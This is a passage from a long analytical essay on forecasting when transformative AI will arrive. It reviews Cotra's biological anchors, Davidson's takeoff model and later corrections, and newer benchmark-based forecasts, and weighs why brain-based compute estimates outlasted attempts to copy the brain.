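The larger part came from the study itself. Alexander says later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy ways to match AlexNet with less computation, but still had plenty of room to improve at the frontier.

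The simplified calculation for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, which gave 2044 using her trends, shows how much each correction matters. Physical compute means the FLOP a training run uses, before any adjustment for better algorithms.

| Trends used | Date for the medium-horizon anchor |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | About 2044 |
| Physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year after 2025 | About 2036 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 | About 2032 |
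| Both changes | About 2030 |

Alexander is therefore right that algorithmic progress was the error that most affected Cotra's forecast. Her spending trend also mattered, because it was accurate up to 2025 but slowed sharply afterwards. Changing both brings the forecast date forward by 14 years, without altering her figures for the brain's computation or the horizon.

The 2030 date depends on trends that may not last. Physical training compute would have to reach about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the gain from algorithms since 2020 would be close to 100,000-fold, the most that Cotra allowed for any anchor.

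The rate of algorithmic progress is also disputed. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* proposes a far higher figure for how quickly the computation needed to match an earlier model falls. A commenter objects that the result comes mainly from including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of computation. Almost any later model looks efficient beside them. If algorithms instead improve only twofold a year, the date in the table's last row moves to about 2032.

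Cotra's model also used single values rather than ranges for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improved. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who criticised this about two years after the report and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. With ranges, the model would have given more weight to early dates. Instead, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

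### Davidson's model and its corrected inputs

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a report for Open Philanthropy that extended Cotra's model to include AI's effect on its own development. He divided the economy's work into tasks and assumed that AI would automate more of them as effective compute grew. In his central case, AI that could do 20% of the tasks, weighted by economic value, needed 100 times the effective compute of AI that could do 1%. AI that could do all of them needed 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that could do 20%.

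In Davidson's model, progress speeds up partway through this climb. AI that can do a fair share of the work attracts investment, which pays for more chips. It also does some of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and AI can soon do even more of that research. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that he expected AI to take about three years to go from 20% of jobs to all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

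Davidson drew on Cotra's work to set the computation needed for full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, so his model still depended indirectly on a brain-based estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives his median date as 2043. The interactive version of his model gave 2040 with his preferred settings.

John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) compared the model with Epoch AI's data. Alexander's review relies on this post but gives different figures. Alexander writes that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, when Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Crox puts actual growth at about 12-fold and expected growth at about 2.5-fold. Alexander also gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical compute, so he may have repeated the number by mistake.

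In Davidson's original settings, physical training compute grew about 1.9-fold a year and algorithms improved about 1.3-fold. Crox reports Epoch AI's figures as four- to fivefold for compute and threefold for algorithms. Davidson therefore underestimated the growth of physical compute about as badly as he underestimated algorithmic progress. Alexander's explanation, that algorithms were the main problem, fits Cotra's forecast up to 2025 better than it fits Davidson's.

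Crox made two changes to the model, and he gives the result of each:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

He then allowed for a slowdown, because a few more years of growth at the current pace would require data centres costing close to $1 trillion. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to about 2035, with a mean of 2030. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but by Crox's account those numbers explain only about half of the change. If the original requirement is kept, they bring the date forward to late 2034.

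The other half comes from dropping the requirement that Davidson took from the biological anchors. Crox started from the best models of late 2024, which he estimated at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, and guessed that they could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. On Davidson's scale, full automation would then take 2 × 10³² FLOP, which is a little more than five orders of magnitude above those models and a five-thousandth of the original figure.

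Crox considered the faster growth uncontroversial and the lower requirement more debatable. He admitted that the share of research AI could automate in 2024 was hard to measure, and thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible. His pessimistic scenario combines the 1% figure with a longer climb to full automation, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP. His replacement for the brain figure therefore also depends on judgement, but forecasters can check it against what AI systems do each year.

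He also lists obstacles that could stop training runs from growing. He expected energy to become a serious constraint at around 10²⁹ physical FLOP, and money, chip production and data at around 10³⁰. The simplified calculation for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor reaches its 2030 date only if training runs exceed 10²⁹ physical FLOP.

### Was the requirement wrong as well?

Alexander describes Cotra's model as sound apart from its trends, but some critics argue that estimating the computation needed for transformative AI was the hard part and that she guessed it badly. A chain of rough guesses can give a useful answer if each is off by no more than a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel. But if one of the numbers has no basis in reality, estimating the others carefully won't help. Averaging several anchors won't help either unless at least some of them are well founded.

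Alexander answers that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. If forecasters keep only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, the date hardly changes, so the result doesn't depend much on the weights given to the anchors. But the remaining anchor could still be wrong, and nobody can check it directly because nobody has trained a transformative model.

A large error in the requirement matters less now that effective compute is growing faster. If Crox's requirement is right, Davidson's was 5,000 times too high. Effective compute takes more than nine years to grow 5,000-fold at Cotra's rate for the years after 2025, about 2.5-fold a year, but less than four years at Epoch AI's rate.

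Alexander also uses METR's results to judge the horizon anchors. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Since AI systems can already do many tasks that take people hours, he rules out the short-horizon anchor. But Cotra's effective horizon length concerns how soon a model gets useful feedback in training, not how long a task it can complete. A model could learn from short examples and still work for hours, so METR's measurements can't rule out her anchor.

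The short-horizon anchor's median estimate is that training transformative AI would take 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 80 times the effective compute of Grok 4. If the trends Epoch AI reports continue, developers would reach that level around 2027. If effective compute goes well past it in the next few years without producing transformative AI, the short-horizon anchor will look too low as well.

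The critics also argue that reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are the kind of change in method that Yudkowsky had said would upset any forecast built on one trend. These models write out a long chain of working before they answer, so they use more computation at run time (often called test-time compute). Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 100 times the training compute of the model before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4.

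Some evidence supports their view. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these developments caused the faster progress, though, and the first change came five months before OpenAI released o1.

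Test-time compute also has limits. In *GATE*, one to two orders of magnitude of extra test-time compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. For example, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP that uses 100 times as much test-time compute might match one trained with 10³¹. Most techniques for using more test-time compute stop helping after a hundredfold increase at most, and even a combination of them rarely helps beyond a few orders of magnitude. A tenfold gain also equals only about a year of growth in effective compute at Epoch AI's rate. Alexander accepts that test-time compute changed the pace of progress, but he thinks the change was too small to explain why Cotra's date was so late.

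Yudkowsky's record here is mixed. He was right that new methods would change how much developers could do with a given amount of computation, and that Cotra's median was probably too late. But he had suspected that the GPT design would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Reasoning models, which are still GPT-style networks with further training, have gone far beyond GPT-4. Alexander also credits him with arguing that AI would come early either because deep learning succeeded quickly, as has happened so far, or because impatient researchers found something better.

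In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky later accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts control its funding, with the median from Cotra's report as his main example. One commenter replies that biological anchors are a bad way to forecast AI but better than all the others. He writes that most people in 2020 acted as if advanced AI were very far off, and that Open Philanthropy used the few arguments available to justify preparing for it within two decades.

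The same commenter thinks Cotra's date was too late mainly because she left out AI's contribution to its own development. This omission can't explain most of the error up to 2025, when AI was doing only a little of the research and algorithms were already improving much faster than she had assumed. He is more persuasive when he criticizes the brain comparison for assuming that technology lags behind nature by a similar factor in different fields. He calls the support for this assumption small and fragile, and suggests comparing nature with the technology of 1950 or 2000 to see whether the gap closes at a similar rate across fields.

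### What forecasters use now

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes one of the most detailed current forecasts. Like Cotra, its members estimate how much effective compute an advanced system needs and when developers will have it. But they no longer base that requirement on the brain. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), they write that AI benchmark results had become better evidence by 2025.

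Their main target is an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. They plotted METR's time horizon against effective compute, guessed what horizon an automated coder would have, and extended the curve to that point. The guess is the weak step, because nobody knows how long a horizon is needed to replace a company's programmers. Nobody knows whether the curve will bend upward before that point, either.

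In a summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The group extrapolates this trend to the revenue it would expect of a company with an automated coder.

The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. In the simplest version of the method, the wait is

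log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

The current uplift is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a factor of 4, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With an uplift of 1.04, the same formula gives about three and a half years.

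All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But its members admit that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed. Alexander had the same worry in 2022 about the agreement among Cotra's anchors. New evidence has also moved the dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

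The group shares Cotra's assumption that a single quantity of training compute determines a system's ability, but calls the idea "increasingly fraught". If developers can get the same ability from different mixtures of pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute, no single number of FLOP is the threshold for that ability, whether forecasters derive the number from a brain or from a benchmark.

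*GATE* appears to be the only major model of 2025 or 2026 that still uses a number derived from the brain's FLOP/s. It takes its training requirement from Cotra, with a central value of about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP and a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. This requirement is one setting among many, and a user can replace it without changing the rest of the model. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings give a date of 2034 for human-level AI.

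Surveys of the field still describe biological anchors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls them the most mechanistically rigorous approach, but it also covers Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023, which uses scaling laws instead of biology to derive an upper limit on the computation required. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* traces forecasts based on computation back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1970 used the estimated number of neurons in the brain and the trend in miniaturisation to predict an intelligent machine by 1993, give or take ten years.

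The AI Futures Project thinks the brain-based forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, have held up surprisingly well. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. It is too early to know whether they were right, but their dates look better than those of contemporaries who thought such AI was centuries away. If they are right, it will be partly by luck, because Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

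Cotra now works at METR and bases her reasoning on its measurements. Her latest statement, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), does not use brain-based estimates. In January 2026 she had predicted that the best AI systems would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with a wide uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. But the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and by March she expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

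She also made an argument that bears on her old long-horizon anchor. People can rarely divide a one-hour programming task among several workers, but they routinely break projects lasting months or years into smaller pieces. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size. She doubted this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project into independent pieces might itself take two months. She put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%, and wrote that she no longer saw any solid trend ruling it out.

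## Why the computation estimate lasted and the plan to copy the brain did not

Most of the forecasts discussed in 2026 no longer start from the brain, but they still depend on how fast computation grows, and *GATE* still takes its training requirement from Cotra. Forecasts that tie the date of AI to microscopes or theories of the cortex have become rare. There are five plausible explanations for the difference:

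- A forecaster needs only one rough number for a benchmark, while an engineer needs a detailed design to make a copy.
- Training finds the design, so nobody has to get it from a brain.
- Computation was the scarce input to AI research, so any forecast stated in computation kept up with progress fairly well.
- Forecasters could adjust the benchmark when it ran into trouble, by moving from run-time compute to training compute and by using a very wide range.
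- The brain figures came close to the computation that useful systems need partly by luck.

Some of these explain why copying failed and others why the benchmark survived, so more than one can be true.

### A rough number and a detailed design

A forecaster can be wrong about the brain's computation by a factor of ten and still get a date within a few years of the right one. Someone copying a brain has much less room for error, and even thirty neurons can be too many to explain. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, quotes a passage from the book *The Idea of the Brain* about a cluster of about thirty neurons that produces a rhythm in a lobster's stomach. Biologists have its connectome and have studied it for decades, but they still can't fully explain how it works. The same neuron can behave quite differently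 in different animals. (Byrnes says he did not check the references behind the passage.)

Blind selection tends to produce designs that rely on incidental physical effects. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip, and the resulting circuit used 37 logic gates to do a job that seemed impossible with those parts. It ran differently on chips that were supposed to be identical, and some of its parts affected each other through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. An engineer who copied only the wiring diagram would have missed part of what made it work.

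The need for detail therefore explains much of the slow progress in emulation, but not why the computation benchmark was useful. The brain's power use, about 20 watts, is also a single number, and it doesn't help forecasters predict dates.

### Training in place of a blueprint

AlexNet's designers didn't need a theory of the visual cortex because the network learned visual features during training. The resulting systems are not much like brains. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", and the magazine reports that computational neuroscientists are comfortable with the difference. Brain-imaging studies have found some similarities between language models and the brain's language areas, but these arose during training rather than from copying the brain.

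*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that the brain would be complicated even if a much simpler design were enough for AI. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. Evolution still could not easily have used that design, because a brain that large would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood that long would give an animal more chances to die. Instincts and specialised circuits reduce both the size and the learning time a brain needs. Kokotajlo concludes that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. A sceptic has to show that AI needs some particular feature of the brain and that developers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power.

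Developers make up for the missing design with data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) estimates that a 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many. The essay attributes much of the gap to what people already know when they start a task. It describes an experiment that Dubey and colleagues published in 2018, in which people played a simple video game. When the researchers disguised the objects, so that a ladder or a monster no longer looked like one, the time players needed rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most of these changes had little effect on a program that learned by trial and error, because it had never used prior knowledge of this kind.

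Training is therefore a good explanation of why nobody had to copy the brain for tasks with plenty of data, such as language. But people still had to invent the transformer and choose what to train it on. The explanation is less convincing for robots, which have far less data to learn from. Zador and colleagues' example of fetching a chess set comes from robotics.

### Birds, aeroplanes and the scarce input

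In the same essay, Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to argue that one measurable input can matter more than understanding. He imagines two people arguing about AI. One expects human-level AI within a few years of developers being able to train a brain-sized network for as long as a human lifetime. The other lists things nobody understands about brains, such as how they learn from so little data.

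Kokotajlo then imagines two people in the late 1800s making the same arguments about flying machines. The sceptic points out that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or how they steer. The optimist thinks the main obstacle is the engine, and expects flight soon after engines produce as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles do.

The history of flight fits the optimist's forecast. Kokotajlo guessed that the power-to-weight ratio was the key, then looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found its ratio close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for other engines, which showed the ratio rising over time and reaching the bird's level at about the time people first flew. This comparison uses the bird as a benchmark for engines and doesn't require anyone to copy its design. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined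 who invented the aeroplane but not the decade in which it was invented.

Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines, most of the steam figures include the weight of the whole locomotive, and the bird figure comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that better data would change the conclusion. But he also estimates that human muscle, at its peak, has about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and that the first aeroplane engines may have been the first engines with a much higher ratio than a person pedalling. The ratio needed for flight could have been anywhere between those of human and bird muscle, so the match with birds may be partly accidental.

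*Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* draws the opposite lesson from the same history. The Wright brothers studied birds at length and used what they learned to develop simple models of lift, which they tested in wind tunnels and gliders. Gliders have no engines, so engine power can't explain what the brothers learned from flying them. A powerful engine can make up for an inefficient design, but it doesn't solve the problem of control, as an error in Kokotajlo's essay shows. He imagined that future engines would make a crude U-shaped craft possible, with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. He later conceded that a low centre of gravity would not keep it steady.

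Other machines may not follow the pattern. Stars show that nuclear fusion is possible, and physicists know it takes enough heat and pressure, but decades of improvement in both have not produced a commercial power station. Flight may also be an easier problem than intelligence, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. Kokotajlo himself calls the aeroplane weak evidence. He wanted a broader study of inventions with natural counterparts to find out whether flight was typical.

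AI research provides more direct evidence. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80 to 90% of the differences in performance between frontier language models to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold in the paper's data. Methods specific to one company explain 14 to 18% of the differences among language models generally. Among smaller models, some companies use computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others. So methods can make a large difference between developers with similar budgets, but at the frontier the growth in computation mattered more.

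This is good evidence that computation was the scarce input. But it covers only large language models scored on one benchmark, so it can't show how much computation a very different kind of AI would have needed. Better algorithms also contributed far more than Cotra expected, so computation was not the only input that mattered.

If computation was the scarce input, however, forecasters could have tracked it without referring to the brain. According to *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026), Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model but replaced its biological estimates with his own figure for the computation required. That scarcity explains why forecasts based on computation lasted, but it is no reason to set the target at the level of a brain.

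### Comparing brains with trained networks

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, tried to put brains and artificial networks on one scale. He proposed that a system's ability depends mainly on the computation it performs while it learns. For most of the animals he multiplied the number of synapses by 100 operations per second and by the time the animal takes to mature. A honeybee has about 10⁹ synapses and matures in about 10⁶ seconds, which gives

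10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁷ operations

For a person, he multiplied 10¹⁶ operations per second by 10⁹ seconds to get 10²⁵ operations. The table shows his figures for eight brains and brain regions beside those for nine artificial networks.

| Brain or brain region | Operations while learning | Artificial networks of similar size on this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | A reader of handwritten digits (10¹⁴) and an Atari game player (4 × 10¹⁵) fall between worm and bee |
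| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ | AlexNet (5 × 10¹⁷) |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ | Deep Speech 2, which transcribes speech (4 × 10¹⁹) |
| Monkey visual cortex | 10²¹ | AlphaGo (5 × 10²⁰) and CLIP, which classifies images (10²¹) |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | None |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | VPT, which plays *Minecraft* (5 × 10²²) |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ | GPT-3 (3 × 10²³) and Chinchilla (6 × 10²³) |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ | None |

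Some of the matches are good. Cannell judged that CLIP sees somewhat better than a monkey, and the two used about the same total computation. Other matches are poor. He thought most people would rank the Atari player with a honeybee or perhaps a lizard, but it used 25 times less computation than the bee and 2,500 times less than the lizard. AlphaGo used more computation than the lizard but can only play Go.

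The choice of cases makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Cannell picked well-known successes, which excluded large training runs that produced nothing useful. The brains he compared also span 14 orders of magnitude, and almost any quantity that grows with brain size would put a worm, a cat and a person in the right order. The long-finned pilot whale would have been a harder test. It has about twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person and matures somewhat sooner, so its total should be similar to ours. Cannell's explanation is partly that the open ocean is a poor place to learn, which is reasonable, but his formula doesn't include that factor.

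Cannell's estimate of the human total also depends on how he converts spikes to operations. A synapse can operate about 100 times a second, but on average it receives a signal only about once a second. Counting only those signals would lower the human total to about 10²³, which is less than GPT-3's. Even on Cannell's higher figure, Grok 4 used about 50 times as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. He had allowed for this by saying that computation only limits ability and that AI might still need new algorithms. His comparison is therefore fair evidence that more computation goes with more ability, but it doesn't show that anything special happens at the human total.

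*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* takes an approach closer to Moravec's. It compares V1, the first visual area of the cortex, with CoAtNet-7, a network that classifies photographs about as well as people do. V1 has 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so the whole brain is about 307 times as large. CoAtNet-7 needs 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image and took 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At ten images per second, the estimates for a whole brain are

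run-time compute: 307 × (2.6 × 10¹²) × 10 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

training compute: 307 × (2 × 10²³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The essay spreads the training total over 18 years to get 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but its own inputs give about 10¹⁷. The run-time estimate is eight times Carlsmith's central figure and well within his range.

That agreement depends on the network and the measure of size used in the comparison. V1 is about 1% of the brain by volume, and scaling by volume instead of neurons cuts both estimates to a third. The choice of network has a larger effect. Carlsmith's example, an image classifier less accurate than CoAtNet-7, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Using it instead would lower the run-time estimate 260-fold and the training estimate 20,000-fold.

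The author also admits that V1 and CoAtNet-7 do not perform equivalent tasks. V1 handles far more detail than the images of about a quarter of a million pixels that CoAtNet-7 processes, and the visual system has to combine glimpses from a moving eye and follow motion. But recognising an object takes several visual areas besides V1. The author noticed most of these problems only after collecting the data, and published the estimate anyway in case it interested someone.

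### Moving the target

Forecasters switched to training compute after computers that matched estimates of the brain's speed had failed to produce human-level AI. In 1998, long before his own forecast came due, Moravec had already described the difference between training a system and running it, so the distinction was not invented to excuse the failure.

The width of the new range is harder to defend, because Cotra's estimates of training compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and for many years almost any outcome would have fit at least one of her anchors. The individual anchors are easier to test. Training runs have passed the uncorrected lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP without producing human-level AI, and have probably passed the corrected figure too.

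*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that averaging the anchors hid their faults. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, which the essay argues are irrelevant to how people evolved. Alexander had answered such criticism by saying that the high and low anchors cancel out. The essay compares this to an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a worst case in which Christ returns and a best case in which aliens share their technology. Those extremes may cancel out, but nobody would trust the 2.5% figure. The comparison is a fair criticism of the argument that an average must be sound because its extremes offset each other, but it is unfair to Cotra's middle anchors, which rely on measurements of real networks.

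One of Cotra's adjustments also had little to do with AI. She estimated how far machine learning lags behind the brain partly by comparing other natural systems with artificial counterparts, such as kidneys with dialysis machines. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports David Schneider-Joseph's objection that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. If so, they can't show how much computation the algorithms of 2020 needed, which is what she wanted to estimate.

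Flexibility can't be the whole explanation, because supporters of copying the brain adjusted their view too. Hawkins, for example, first said that AI had to wait for neuroscience, and later said, with Zador and colleagues, that neuroscience would speed it up. The weaker claim no longer implied a date, so forecasters had little use for it, but they could still get a date from the computation estimate after it moved to training compute.

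### How much of the agreement is luck

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander thinks the anchors fit well with AI's progress since 2020 and with how far it still seems to have to go. He can't tell whether the method worked as intended or Cotra was lucky. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, training compute rose from 3 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or to about 10²⁹ after allowing for better algorithms. Language models became widely useful during those five years, so even a benchmark picked at random from that range of more than five orders of magnitude would have looked roughly right. The match is still some evidence for the method, because an estimate based on the brain could have come out at 10¹⁵ or 10⁴⁰.

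Language learning gives another reason to suspect luck. By Carlsmith's figure, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 12 years, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for each of the 100 million words the child hears. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, about 13,000 times less than the child's brain uses per word. But a model trained on 10 trillion tokens reads 100,000 times as many words, so its total is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about eight times the child's.

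The totals are similar because two enormous differences nearly cancel. The comparison is crude, since most of the child's computation goes to seeing, moving and other things besides words. The scaling laws don't require the differences to cancel, and an algorithm that learned from as few words as a child does could need a very different total amount of computation.

### When the benchmark assumes a design

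*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021) shows a limit to using the brain's computation as a guide to AI of any design. Byrnes asks what would follow if human intelligence came from a learning algorithm that was fundamentally different from deep learning, simple enough for people to understand, and still undiscovered. He also assumes that researchers will eventually find it, and that nobody will build transformative AI another way first. He calls this roughly Hawkins's view and doesn't fully believe it himself.

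On these assumptions, Cotra's reasons for giving the lifetime anchor only 5% are no longer convincing. A different algorithm might not follow the scaling laws of deep networks. It is also unsurprising that no company has already built transformative AI so cheaply, because, as Byrnes points out, no company can run an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

Byrnes also rejects the factor of about a thousand that Cotra added for the inefficiency of machines. He argues that a brain-like algorithm should learn from about as little data as a brain does, and that once engineers understood it, they could probably run it with fewer operations than a simulation of neurons would need. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He considers it plausible (a probability above 25%) that training would cost less than $10 million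 and that industrial systems would follow within ten years of the discovery.

When a commenter asked why anyone should accept his assumptions, Byrnes replied that he was arguing only for what followed from them. Even so, his argument changes what the lifetime anchor means. If AI learns as the brain does, 10²⁴ FLOP is a reasonable estimate or even a high one, but the date depends on when someone discovers the algorithm, as in the blueprint view. If AI learns as deep networks do, the estimate needs large corrections based on machine learning, and those corrections largely determine the result.

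The benchmark is therefore only partly neutral about design. If Carlsmith is right about the brain, at least one method can produce human intelligence with that much computation. To predict a date, a forecaster must also say which method engineers will use, or assume that different methods need similar amounts of computation.

Byrnes's other argument makes copying the brain's design more plausible than the record of the brain projects suggests. In his essay on brain-inspired AI, he separates what a circuit does from how it does it. The lobster's neurons produce their rhythm by a very complicated mechanism, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. He thinks the same holds for anything useful the neocortex does. On this view, copying the algorithm behind human intelligence could be easier than fully explaining a worm, because a full explanation would have to cover every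 detail of the worm's neurons, and any of those details might be an accident or might matter only once in several generations.

If Byrnes is right, the Human Brain Project and the worm simulations were poor tests of this version of the blueprint, because they tried to reproduce mechanisms. The lobster example favours his argument, though, because anyone can see that its neurons produce a rhythm. Nobody has described what the neocortex does precisely enough for someone to write a program that does the same, and Jonas and Kording's failure to explain a simple chip suggests that finding a circuit's function can also be hard. Byrnes himself calls his expectation of success within a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

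By 2026 Byrnes was using the brain both as a design to copy and as a measure of computation. In *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he guesses that one gaming graphics card could both train and run a human-level AI. In the comments, he says he based this guess mainly on an estimate of how much computation a brain does. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a card would need more than 300 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and in a year of training it could perform only 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. He must therefore expect the brain's algorithm to need much less computation than Carlsmith's figure implies, or the card to perform many more operations per second by using less precise arithmetic.

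The essay argues that most ways of learning from less data would take more computation than leading systems use now. It also suggests that a child may get as much data from sight, hearing and touch as a language model gets from text. Byrnes replies that deafblind people are about as intelligent as anyone else, although they lack nearly all of that sensory data.

### Findings that would help decide

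Later results could strengthen some of the explanations and weaken others:

| Finding | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Researchers fully map and record one animal's nervous system and soon have a working copy | Copying had failed for lack of detail |
| Larger networks with more data give robots an animal's agility | Training can replace the blueprint |
| Progress slows sharply when training compute stops growing, although research continues | Computation was the scarce input |
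| Developers pass one anchor after another, and forecasters keep choosing higher ones | The benchmark survived because it was flexible |
| A new kind of algorithm matches current models with a ten-thousandth of their computation | The agreement with the brain was partly luck |
| Most inventions with a natural counterpart worked soon after matching it on one measurable quantity | The agreement with the brain was more than luck |

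Driving could test whether AI needs a brain-like algorithm. Byrnes says that no general learning algorithm can yet spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, as a teenager can. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger version would need over 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. If it succeeded, that would suggest that developers can make up for the lack of a brain-like algorithm with more computation. If researchers instead succeeded with a new algorithm that used no more computation than a brain, that would be good evidence for Byrnes's view, and the brain would look better both as a design to copy and as a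 measure of computation.
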